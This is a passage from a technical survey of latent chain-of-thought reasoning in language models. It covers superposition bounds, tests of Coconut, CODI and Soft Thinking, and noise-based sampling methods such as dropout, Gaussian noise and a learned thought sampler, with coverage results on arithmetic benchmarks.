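A vector with a limited number of dimensions can keep only so many nodes apart. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, worked out a limit for soft tokens. Suppose there are $v$ possible states and a soft token averages $B$ of them. A later layer should be able to tell which $B$ they were, even if an error of size up to $\delta$ shifts the vector. Each possible set then needs its own ball of radius $\delta$, and none of the balls may overlap. All of them must fit inside a ball of radius $1+\delta$, because the embeddings have length at most 1. Comparing volumes in $d$ dimensions gives

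$$\binom{v}{B} \le \left(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\right)^d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d \ge \frac{B \log(v/B)}{\log(2/\delta)}$$

With 1,000 states and $\delta = 0.1$, holding ten paths takes at least 16 dimensions, and holding a hundred takes at least 77. GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can hold at most a few hundred paths. A trained model may hold far fewer, but a ProsQA puzzle has only a handful of branches, so having too few dimensions is unlikely to be what prevents GPT-2 from following them.

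Gozeten and colleagues tested the effect of width on a puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest total that is not negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. The running total after the first number is 2 or −2, and after the second it is 3, 1, −1 or −3. Their method, CoT2, trains each soft token to be the average of the running totals along $B$ chosen routes, so superposition is an explicit training target. With four numbers there are 16 routes, and small models trained from scratch got these shares of the puzzles right:

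| Routes averaged | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary written steps) | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

Averaging all 16 routes was much better than following one in the wider models, but no better in the narrowest. The entropy of the soft tokens confirms that the model represented several possible totals at once. In a 32-dimensional model, the entropy matched an even spread over about two totals after the first number, four after the second and seven after the third, where a perfect spread would be two, four and eight. It then fell sharply at the answer.

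Each additional number doubles the routes. Gozeten and colleagues also designed by hand a one-layer transformer that solves the puzzle exactly and reserves separate dimensions for every route. It uses 32 dimensions for four numbers and about two million for twenty.

They also proved when a superposition can stand in for sampling. The proof assumes that the next step depends only on the question and the latest token, and that the model's output for a mixture is the same mixture of its outputs for the separate tokens. Suppose a soft token is 0.6 "subtract" and 0.4 "add". On its own, "subtract" leads to the answer 18 with probability 0.9 and to 20 with probability 0.1, and "add" does the reverse. The mixture must then give 18 a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and 20 a probability of 0.42. These are the proportions that a very large number of sampled written chains would produce,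 and the soft-token chain computes them in one run. (A variant that averages $K$ sampled tokens at each step estimates them about as well as $K$ written chains.)

The prediction held up well on the sign puzzle, where a model that wrote its steps needed several attempts to approach what CoT2 achieved with one. The assumption is reasonable for this puzzle because a running total summarises everything that came before. Experiments can show whether large language models treat mixtures this way.

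### Certainty as a measure of exploration

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* offers a more general argument that latent reasoning explores better. It treats reasoning as a walk through a graph of decisions and compares the model's next-step probabilities $p_u$ with an ideal explorer that gives each of the $B$ valid options the same probability:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{u} \log \frac{1/B}{p_u}$$

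This divergence is zero when the options are equally likely and grows without limit as any valid option's probability approaches zero. For two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.61.

One theorem states that the divergence of written reasoning tends to infinity as the model grows more certain. It assumes that the probabilities at each step come from a distribution whose concentration $\kappa$ lies almost entirely on one option, leaving each of the other $B-1$ options about $c/\kappa$ for a constant $c$. The divergence then grows roughly as $\frac{B-1}{B}\log\kappa$. The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Raising the temperature also changes the result. At a temperature of 4, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.76 and 0.24, and the divergence drops to 0.16.

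The companion theorem gives a finite upper bound on the divergence for Coconut. It assumes that the hidden states settle into a bounded region, which the paper supports with plots of example chains, and that Coconut's training amounts to compressing the past steps while keeping what helps to predict the later ones. The paper derives from these assumptions that no option ever has a probability above $1-\delta$, for some fixed $\delta$, and then that the divergence is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\log\delta - c$, where $c$ is now a different constant. The last step fails when there are three or more options, because capping the largest probability doesn't prevent another from being zero. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy a cap of 0.6, but their divergence is infinite.

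Even if the bound is correct, it does not measure exploration in the sense of producing different trajectories. A written chain that takes an option with probability 0.01 has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 attempts, whereas a latent chain whose probe shows two options at 0.5 each will produce the same vectors every time. The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers a single chain and that methods such as majority voting add exploration by sampling several. Its measurements are also limited. Coconut's highest token probability stayed below 0.6 during a ProsQA chain, but the plot shows only one puzzle.

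The paper's claim that an uncommitted state is more vulnerable to error is better supported. If the top option has probability $I$, its logit exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\log\frac{I}{1-I}$. This bound is 4.6 at $I = 0.99$ but only 0.4 at $I = 0.6$, where a much smaller error can change the decision. The paper's experiments also support the comparison of tokens to telephone relays that remove small errors. As random noise added to the computation increased, the written model's accuracy stayed level up to a threshold and then fell, while the latent model's accuracy declined from the start.

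### Pretrained models follow the top token

*Soft Thinking* feeds weighted averages of embeddings to an unmodified model, so it directly tests whether ordinary language models can use a mixture. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B on AIME competition problems. At each step where the model produced a soft token, the paper ran the model with three different inputs: the full mixture, only the most probable token, and only the second most probable. It compared the resulting predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap. The mixture and the top token gave nearly identical predictions, while the divergence between the mixture and the second token was often close to its maximum.

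Models given soft tokens could follow the top token closely largely because the mixtures are lopsided. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured the weights in QwQ-32B's soft tokens and found an average entropy of 0.18, about that of a 95-to-5 split. Even a model that blended its options perfectly would follow the top token closely if that token made up 95% of the input.

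A further experiment in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* removes this doubt. It used steps at which the two leading tokens pointed towards different continuations, and set their weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. It then applied the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the decoding matrix to show the highest-scoring tokens at that depth. In the first two or three layers, these included continuations of both tokens. In later layers, continuations of the first token took over completely, while those of the second faded until few remained except those shared by both. A perfect blend would have kept both to the end, in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, so the mixing assumption behind CoT2's proof does not hold for this model.

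Because the top token dominates at each step, it also shapes the next mixture, and the chain ends up close to greedy decoding. The match is not exact, since the extra information in the mixture occasionally changes the reasoning. Across eight benchmarks, soft tokens averaged 2 to 6 points lower than ordinary sampling for each of three 32-billion-parameter models.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues traced the effect to pretraining. They fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens, which rules out unequal proportions as the cause. The entropy of its predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, but stayed high in a copy with random parameters. The drop also grew steadily across checkpoints saved during pretraining. Next-token prediction rewards a model for committing to one token, and after billions of predictions the model apparently treats a mixture as a blurred version of a single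 token.

They also question whether mixing tokens is the right goal. Many of QwQ-32B's mixtures combined punctuation marks or formatting characters rather than different ways to solve a problem.

### Removing and swapping the thoughts

Coconut and CODI train the model to use its thoughts, so a model trained with either might succeed where an unmodified model fails. To test whether the thoughts help, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA with Coconut's curriculum, then had them choose between the two candidate answers without any thoughts. They repeated the test on small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

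| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly needed their continuous thoughts to reach the answer. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded those thoughts, the final answer ranked highest from the beginning, whereas in written reasoning the next node on the route ranked highest until the last step. The fine-tuned models appear to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through their thoughts. In the models trained from scratch, the next correct node ranked highest at the intermediate steps and its wrong neighbours still had substantial weight, as expected in a breadth-first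 search.

The 13.8% figure probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute, since guessing between the two candidates would give 50%. A model that scores below chance must often output some other node, perhaps because it never learned to answer so early. Across three training runs, the two-layer model averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Even so, the contrast with the fine-tuned models is very large.

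Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion about fine-tuned models by stopping Coconut and CODI after zero to five of their six thoughts and checking whether the answer changed. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, a similar set of puzzles, the answer almost never changed, even with no thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning steps needed 47% to 98% of them to reach a stable answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected that Coconut's high score on ProsQA came from its training, because latent models learn from worked solutions that direct-answer models never see. To test this, they trained single models that could answer directly, with written reasoning, or through latent thoughts, using the same data for all three. Coconut's advantage over direct answers on the logic puzzles disappeared, and CODI scored within 0.4 points of direct answers. The original gain seems to come from what the model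 learned during training, with little or no contribution from search while answering.

On arithmetic problems, by contrast, the models do use at least some of their thoughts, but these look like steps of one solution. In a problem about the time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, the top decoded tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Across models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a complete reference solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems. This is not evidence of a parallel search, although finding one solution among the top ten tokens does not rule out others.

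Swapping thoughts between questions tests whether the thoughts determine the answer. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) changed one number in an arithmetic problem to create a twin with a different answer, then gave the model the original question with its reasoning for the twin. The model's answer matched the twin's in 97% of pairs with written reasoning, 32% with CODI and 7% with Coconut. Some of this gap arises because latent models often get the twin wrong in the first place. But Coconut solves about 36% of such problems, well above 7%, so its answers must depend mainly on the question.

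### When models learn superposition

The clear cases of superposition come from small models trained from scratch on puzzles where one token stands for one state and following several states at once is useful. Their training also favored superposition. CoT2 sets the mixture as an explicit target. Zhu and colleagues did not need to show their graph model the alternative paths, but training it to name a node at every distance from the start encouraged it to track how far the search had reached.

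It is unclear which of these conditions matters most, because the fine-tuned and from-scratch models of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues differ in pretraining, vocabulary and the details of the curriculum. Size does not explain the difference, since a from-scratch model with GPT-2's depth and width still relied on its latent thoughts. Small models that learned to write out the steps before switching to latent thoughts still developed superposition, so learning to write out the steps does not rule it out. Given the results with Pythia, large-scale pretraining on ordinary text is the most likely obstacle, but nobody has shown how to remove that obstacle from a large model.

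Width also matters. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the model deeper and narrower while keeping it at about 15 million parameters, accuracy fell from 96.0% with 2 layers and 768 dimensions to 72.4% with 12 layers and 320 dimensions. The narrow model did almost as well without its thoughts, at 70.0%. This agrees with CoT2's finding that a vector needs enough dimensions before parallel paths become useful.

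### Settling on one answer

Even a perfect superposition has to end in a single answer. This is easy in graph search because the question names two candidates, and the model only has to check which one its last thought contains. But the thought does not record how the search reached each node. In the example with six links, the third thought contains nodes A to F with equal weight, but not the fact that the route to F went through C and E. To answer a question about the route, the model would have to go back and choose one.

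An arithmetic problem does not list candidate answers. If the mixing assumption held and the final probabilities were 0.58 for 18 and 0.42 for 20, greedy decoding would return 18 every time. The model would produce the result of a majority vote in one run, which is valuable, but like the vote, it would be wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong.

Sampling the answer from those probabilities would return 20 in 42% of attempts, so an ideal superposition could match the coverage of written reasoning. But all the attempts would share the same thoughts, so a verifier that judges the reasoning could not tell the right answer from the wrong one. Reinforcement learning would also still have only one line of reasoning to learn from.

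## Adding noise to hidden states

If a single continuous thought does not carry several lines of reasoning, a latent model has to explore through several runs that differ from one another. The simplest way to make them differ is to disturb the hidden states at random. Two groups tried this on Coconut in October 2025. Wang and colleagues left dropout on while the model reasoned (*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*), and You and colleagues compared dropout with Gaussian noise. Dropout and Gaussian noise both raise coverage, but the gain varies from less than one point to about twenty, depending on the model and the test. Later work replaced the fixed noise with noise that a small network learns to direct.

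### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Dropout, originally a training technique, sets a random share $p$ of a layer's outputs to zero on each pass and usually scales up the rest to compensate. This discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one output. Developers normally switch dropout off after training so that the model behaves consistently. Monte Carlo dropout is the practice of leaving it on.

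In You and colleagues' version, the model reads the question once and then generates each trajectory separately. Before every thought, the program draws a mask $m_t$ of random zeros and ones, and the model computes the thought with the masked network:

$$m_{t,i} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p), \qquad h_{t+1} = f_{\theta \odot m_t}(h_{1:t}, x)$$

The dropout mask acts after the feed-forward part of every transformer layer. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, a rate of 0.1 removes about 77 outputs per layer. After the last latent thought, dropout is turned off and the full network generates the answer. Wang and colleagues also confined dropout to the latent steps, and used the same rate as in training.

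Gaussian noise leaves the network alone and changes the vector it produces. Every coordinate of a thought receives its own random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$h_t^* = h_t + \epsilon_t, \quad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h^*_{1:t}, x)$$

Each noisy thought becomes the input for the next, so noise added at the first step affects all later steps, which also receive noise of their own.

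### The argument from uncertainty

You et al. took both methods from the theory of uncertainty in neural networks. This theory distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge and shrinks with more training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input and does not shrink with more data.

They use dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty. Many settings of a network's weights $\omega$ would fit the training data $D$ about equally well, and an ideal prediction would average over all of them:

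$$p(h \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega \mid D)}\big[\,p(h \mid x, \omega)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the next thought. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that dropout approximates it, with each mask standing for one draw from the plausible weights. The thoughts produced under different masks should then be close together when the training data clearly determine the next thought, and more spread out when they don't. Dropout would share this useful property with the next-token distribution, which also gives more variety when several continuations make sense.

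For Gaussian noise, the argument uses a linear approximation. If $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each input, then

$$f(h + \epsilon) \approx f(h) + J\epsilon, \qquad \text{Var}[f(h+\epsilon)] \approx \sigma^2 J J^\top$$

Under this approximation, noise leaves the average next thought unchanged and spreads individual samples most in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. You et al. treat adding noise as a simulation of aleatoric uncertainty.

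Neither argument shows that the samples will be good. The user chooses $\sigma$, so it does not measure any ambiguity in the question, and a network can be very sensitive in directions that lead to nonsense. The case for dropout is stronger, but the theory draws one set of weights for a whole prediction, whereas the algorithm draws a new mask for every thought, so a chain of six thoughts passes through six different networks. *GTS*, which introduces the learned noise, also argues that estimating uncertainty and searching for a solution are different tasks. An accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty may not produce even one trajectory that reaches the right answer.

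### How large the noise is

A small number per coordinate adds up to a long vector. In $d$ dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length of about

$$\|\epsilon\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the noise vector's length is about 13.9. It hardly varies between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so almost every perturbed thought ends up the same distance from the original. Whether 13.9 is a small or large change depends on the length of the thought itself, which the formula doesn't include.

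Hidden states differ greatly in length. *Fill the GAP* (2026) found that the vectors a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model feeds back to itself are about 290 times as long as its text embeddings. In Wang and colleagues' study of Coconut, the thoughts in one chain lie a root-mean-square distance of about 20 units from their common centre. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore moves each thought about 70% of that distance.

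Coconut nevertheless works well with noise of this size, probably because most of the noise points in directions the model hardly uses. Wang and colleagues scored how evenly Coconut's thoughts spread over the 768 dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got about 0.013. Points spread evenly over only 11 of those dimensions would get the same score. Gaussian noise spreads over all 768, so only about 1.4% of its squared length falls within any given 11. The displacement within those 11 is about 1.7, compared with 13.9 across all 768.

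Another possible reason is that the exact content of a thought sometimes matters little. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tested this on a model that switches between text and latent steps, using problems that it normally solved every time. Replacing each latent state with zeros reduced accuracy to 33.3%. Replacing it with a random vector of the same norm lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points, compared with 19.0 points for skipping the latent step altogether. The paper's explanation is that the useful computation happens in the single transition into latent mode, which a random vector of normal norm leaves intact. If other models behave similarly, noise can change a thought a great deal without changing the answer.

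One remedy for the scale problem is to measure noise relative to the thought. Ouali and colleagues added noise whose length was $\sigma$ times that of the thought. They tested six values of $\sigma$ and looked for the largest that kept single-attempt accuracy within two points of the model without noise. This was 0.5 for CODI and 2 for Coconut. The symbol $\sigma$ means different things in different papers, so their settings cannot be compared directly.

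### How much coverage rises

Wang and colleagues found that dropout made Coconut slightly less accurate on a single attempt, but coverage rose steadily with more samples. On GSM8K, coverage rose from 31.1% with one sample to 38.7% with four and 44.4% with 32, which was above the accuracy of a single written solution. The 32 samples contained only about three different answers per problem on average.

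In work presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, You and colleagues tested more models and both kinds of noise. Their main experiments used Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, and CoLaR, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B in which each thought compresses several written tokens. Besides GSM8K, they used GSM8K-Hard, which has the same kind of problem with larger numbers, and MultiArith, an easier set. For each method they searched for the noise strength that gave the highest coverage with 64 samples, so their curves show each method at its best. They also recommend ranges of noise strength for people who don't want to repeat the search. The last column below converts their values of $\sigma$ into lengths.

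| Backbone | Dropout rate | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 768 dimensions | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 13.9 to 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2,048 dimensions | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.5 to 1.4 |

Within a range, one setting worked on every dataset with negligible loss, but the best settings for the two backbones differed by a factor of ten or more. Both methods therefore control the spread with a single parameter, as temperature does, but its setting does not transfer from one model to another.

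The backbone may not be the cause, however. *GTS* used CODI on the same Llama model and reported stable improvements with a dropout rate of 0.1, several times the recommended maximum. The number of thoughts could explain the difference. CODI generates six, while You and colleagues allowed their Llama-based models up to 64, so small disturbances could have many more steps to build up.

With tuned settings, coverage rose with every increase in the number of samples, though by less each time. Dropout beat Gaussian noise at almost every sample size. CODI was clearly better than Coconut with one sample, but their coverage was nearly the same with 64. CODI's extra training apparently made its first sample more reliable without greatly increasing the number of problems it could solve at all.

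Results on other models were less even:

| Model | Test | One deterministic attempt | Coverage with 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-SFT, 1B | GSM8K | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Render-of-Thought, 2B | GSM8K | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Render-of-Thought, 4B | GSM8K | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Render-of-Thought, 4B | GSM8K-Hard | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Render-of-Thought, 4B | MATH500 | 20.3% | 22.0% |

Render-of-Thought learns its latent steps from images of written reasoning. With 16 attempts, its larger version gained 1.7 points on MATH500, or eight or nine of the set's 500 competition problems. You et al. present these results as evidence that the method extends to larger models. The gains are consistent in direction but too small for any selection method to recover much. Latent-SFT gained 20 points with fewer parameters than either version of Render-of-Thought, so size alone doesn't determine how well dropout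 works.

Two papers from October 2026 repeated parts of the comparison, with less favourable results. Ouali and colleagues used their relative noise on models with a Llama 3.2 1B backbone. With 16 samples, coverage was only 4.6 points above the deterministic answer for Coconut, 3.5 points for CODI and 0.8 points for PCCoT, which refines all its thoughts in parallel. These models gained 3.5 to 9.0 points between one and 32 samples, while a model that wrote out its steps gained 10.8. *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested dropout and Gaussian noise on the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. Moderate dropout helped and strong dropout hurt, as You and colleagues had found, but additional samples helped relatively little with Gaussian noise.

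Both papers use noise as a baseline that their own methods are meant to beat. Ouali and colleagues chose a noise strength that protected the accuracy of single attempts, which may be too weak for the best coverage, whereas You and colleagues optimised coverage directly. We can safely conclude that noise helps, but it is much less certain that it helps as much as sampling tokens does.

### Drift and radial spread

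To find out what separates dropout from Gaussian noise, You and colleagues measured how far apart the sampled thoughts were. At step $t$, they averaged the cosine dissimilarity over all pairs of samples:

$$d_t = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_t^{(i)}, h_t^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

This diversity score is 0 if all the thoughts point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Coverage was highest at moderate diversity. The samples repeated the same mistakes when diversity was too low, and the reasoning broke down when it was too high. Beyond the peak, coverage fell sharply with dropout but held steady or improved with Gaussian noise.

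Dropout produced similar diversity at all six steps of Coconut's reasoning. With Gaussian noise, diversity rose and fell from step to step, because a fixed $\sigma$ changes a thought vector with a small norm proportionally more than one with a large norm.

You et al. then plotted the sampled thoughts for one easy and one hard question using t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Dropout moved the thoughts away from the deterministic one in particular directions, forming dense streaks, while Gaussian noise scattered them in all directions. On the easy question, correct thoughts lay close to the deterministic one, and strong dropout moved samples away from them. On the hard question, the correct thoughts were farther away, and dropout was more likely to reach them.

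This fits the linear approximation. Gaussian noise leaves the average thought roughly where it was, whereas dropout can shift the average as well as spread the samples. Dropout also works through the network's own layers, so it probably moves thoughts more in the directions that the model uses and less in the hundreds of others. But the evidence is two t-SNE plots, and t-SNE distorts distances. In the firework, many samples seem to sit near the centre, although in 768 dimensions almost all of them must lie at about the same distance from it.

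### The cost compared with written reasoning

Adding noise to latent models is only worthwhile if several latent attempts take less compute than the written attempts they replace. You et al. compared the two on GPT-2, counting the steps each method takes relative to answering directly.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | Relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, one attempt | 16.5% | 4.3% | 1 |
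| Direct answer, coverage at 4 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| Written steps, one attempt | 42.9% | 9.8% | 30 |
| Written steps, coverage at 4 | 50.7% | 11.6% | 120 |
| Coconut, one attempt | 34.0% | 7.0% | 6 |
| Coconut, coverage at 4 | 46.7% | 9.5% | 24 |

Four attempts with Coconut covered 46.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 50.7% for four written solutions, and took a fifth of the steps. Sampling improved coverage more for Coconut (12.7 points) than for written solutions (7.8 points). On one H100, 32 latent attempts took 1.3 seconds per question, compared with 9.8 seconds for 32 written ones.

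Four latent attempts took 24 steps in total, compared with 30 for a single written solution, and at least one of the four was correct more often than the written solution was. But the four attempts can give different answers, so one has to be chosen. When a trained scorer called LatentRM chose among them, accuracy was 34.5%, barely better than Coconut without noise. Taking fewer steps is therefore useful mainly in applications that can check answers.

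Wang and colleagues had reported 38.7% for the same model, test and number of samples, eight points below the result from You and colleagues. Their baseline Coconut model was weaker, and they did not tune the dropout rate. Many of the differences between competing noise methods are smaller than this gap between two reproductions of one method.

### Learning where to add noise

Dropout and Gaussian noise treat every question alike. The Gaussian Thought Sampler, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *GTS*, adds a small network that reads the current hidden state and decides how to disturb it. The network has two parts, each with two layers. One predicts a mean $\mu$ for every coordinate of the disturbance and the other a standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then draws the disturbance $z_k$ and adds it to the thought:

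$$z_k = \mu_\phi(h_k) + \sigma_\phi(h_k) \odot \epsilon_k, \quad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \tilde{h}_k = h_k + z_k$$

The sampler can therefore shift the hidden states in a chosen direction as well as add random variation. A non-zero mean moves all the samples the same way, and a small standard deviation in some coordinate keeps the noise in that coordinate small. The language model, or backbone, stays frozen, and the sampler adds only 1.8% more parameters to Coconut on GPT-2 and 1.2% to CODI on Llama 3.2 1B.

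Training needs a likelihood for each disturbance, and a Gaussian has one in closed form:

$$\log q_\phi(z_k \mid h_k) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{z_{k,i}-\mu_{k,i}}{\sigma_{k,i}}\right)^2 + 2\log\sigma_{k,i} + \log 2\pi\right]$$

Adding a known vector to $z_k$ doesn't change its density, so this is also the density of the disturbed thought. It restores the policy ratio that deterministic latent reasoning lacks. Wang and colleagues could therefore train the sampler with GRPO on 20,000 questions, drawing 32 trajectories for each and rewarding those that reached the right answer. A smaller part of the reward favoured confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Without it, coverage was lower, and the difference grew with the number of samples. (The surrogate-policy method of *SLPO* (2026) uses dropout instead, at a rate of 0.1, to produce its training attempts.)

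The policy ratio becomes unmanageable in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose that for one coordinate $\sigma$ is 0.5, the sampler drew 0.5, and an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.1. The likelihood of that draw rises by a factor of 1.2. If all 768 coordinates changed in the same way, the ratio for the whole vector would be about $10^{60}$. Wang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the log-density over the coordinates instead of summing it, which brings the ratio in this example back to 1.2. The average still ranks updates correctly, but it no longer gives the true policy ratio, so the method only resembles GRPO. They also clip the ratio to between −20 and 20. A ratio can't be negative and the usual upper limit is about 1.2, so this clipping can rarely have any effect. Stability must come mainly from other parts of the training, such as a penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of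 the sampler.

Two further choices keep the noise from disappearing. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum of about 0.135 for every standard deviation. On Coconut, this guarantees noise with a length of at least 3.7. CODI normalises each thought before feeding it back, which might weaken the noise, so they add the noise after the normalisation.

### Measuring whether a sample helps

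Coverage shows whether sampling worked but not why. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how each trajectory changed the probability of the right answer. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability the model gives to the first token of the right answer after trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tau^{\text{det}}$ be the deterministic trajectory. The sampling gain for a question is the largest increase in log-odds among 32 samples:

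$$\text{SG} = \max_{k \le 32}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau_k)}{1-p(\tau_k)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^{\text{det}})}{1-p(\tau^{\text{det}})}\right]$$

If the deterministic chain gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and the best sample gives it 0.4, the gain is 1.79, because the odds have improved sixfold. Wang and colleagues report the average gain over all GSM8K test questions and the share of questions on which it exceeded 0.5. They also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without sampling, to measure how much sampling changed the output, for better or worse.

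| Model and sampling method | Average gain | Share above 0.5 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps: token sampling | 9.94 | 62% | 0.29 |
| GPT-2, written steps: dropout 0.1 | 9.64 | 58% | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, written steps: dropout 0.5 | 3.89 | 57% | 0.67 |
| Coconut: dropout 0.1 | 1.09 | 61% | 0.05 |
| Coconut: dropout 0.5 | −0.87 | 40% | 0.28 |
| Coconut: Gaussian noise | 0.34 | 51% | 0.20 |
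| Coconut: learned sampler | 1.84 | 82% | 0.11 |
| CODI: dropout 0.1 | 0.53 | 31% | 0.01 |
| CODI: dropout 0.5 | 0.47 | 39% | 0.06 |
| CODI: Gaussian noise | 0.11 | 38% | 0.15 |
| CODI: learned sampler | 1.15 | 70% | 0.10 |

Token sampling has a much larger gain than mild dropout in Coconut, 9.94 against 1.09, but the two figures come from different models. When a model writes out its solution, the text usually contains an answer before the model has to repeat it, so the probability of the right token is close to either 0 or 1. One sample that gets the arithmetic right can then raise the log-odds greatly. Coconut's probabilities are less extreme, which leaves less room for such jumps. The share of questions with a gain above 0.5 is less sensitive to these jumps, and it is almost equal for the two methods, at 62% and 61%.

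Mild dropout did nearly as well as token sampling in the text model too, so the next-token distribution is not that model's only source of useful randomness. But the text model also rounds each disturbed hidden state to a token, which may remove much of the damage, while Coconut carries the damage into the next step.

Comparisons within one model are more informative, but they have their own bias. Because the gain is the best of 32 samples, it can be positive even if the noise does not tend to help. If noise shifted the log-odds randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 32 draws would still show an average gain of about 1.0. The 1.09 for mild dropout in Coconut is therefore no evidence that dropout finds good directions. The −0.87 for strong dropout means that even the best of 32 samples was, on average, worse than no noise. Compared with mild dropout, the learned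 sampler raised the average gain by 0.75 and the share of questions with a clear gain by 21 points. This is reasonable evidence that learning helped, although a wider spread alone would also have raised the average.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways that fixed noise can fail. Under-exploration leaves the model's answer almost unchanged, as with mild dropout in CODI, where the divergence is 0.01. Over-exploration changes the answer greatly by damaging the reasoning, as with strong dropout in Coconut. The learned sampler falls between these extremes on both models.

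### Coverage with the learned sampler

The learned sampler had the highest coverage at moderate and large sample sizes. As the number of samples increased to 128, its coverage rose from about 35% to 55% on Coconut and from about 48% to 58% on CODI. The same samplers, without further training, also did better than fixed noise on GSM8K-Hard, MultiArith and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems.

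The trained sampler was compared with fixed noise that nobody had tuned for these models. The Gaussian baseline used $\sigma = 1$, which is above the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that You and colleagues recommend for GPT-2 and gives the noise a length of 27.7 on Coconut. The dropout baselines used rates of 0.1 and 0.5, with nothing in between, although 0.2 was the default in You and colleagues' experiments on choosing answers. The sampler's advantage over well-tuned fixed noise is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the curves.

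With only two samples, both the learned sampler and Gaussian noise could fall slightly below the deterministic model, because every sample contained noise. Including the noise-free chain as one of the samples would prevent any loss of coverage, since its answer would always be among the candidates.

The trained samplers adapted to their backbones, behaving differently on the two models. To compare a sampler's steering with its random noise, Wang and colleagues divided the size of the predicted mean by the size of the predicted standard deviation. On Coconut, this ratio alternated from one thought to the next, with typical values between 0.3 and 0.5. Coconut learns two thoughts for each written step, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first consolidates information while the second allows more variation. On CODI, the steering was strongest at the second thought and weaker afterwards.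 The explanations for these patterns remain conjectures.

### Why more variety did not mean more coverage

Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers per question than the learned sampler but had lower coverage. The earlier study of Coconut found the same thing in a cleaner experiment. It replaced from 0% to 100% of every thought with random noise and drew five samples per question.

| Share of noise in the thought | Distinct answers | Correct answers among five | Coverage at 5 |
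|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 39.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.22 | 1.24 | 34.8% |
| 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.55 | 20.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.62 | 0.37 | 15.6% |
| 1.0 | 2.49 | 0.32 | 12.6% |

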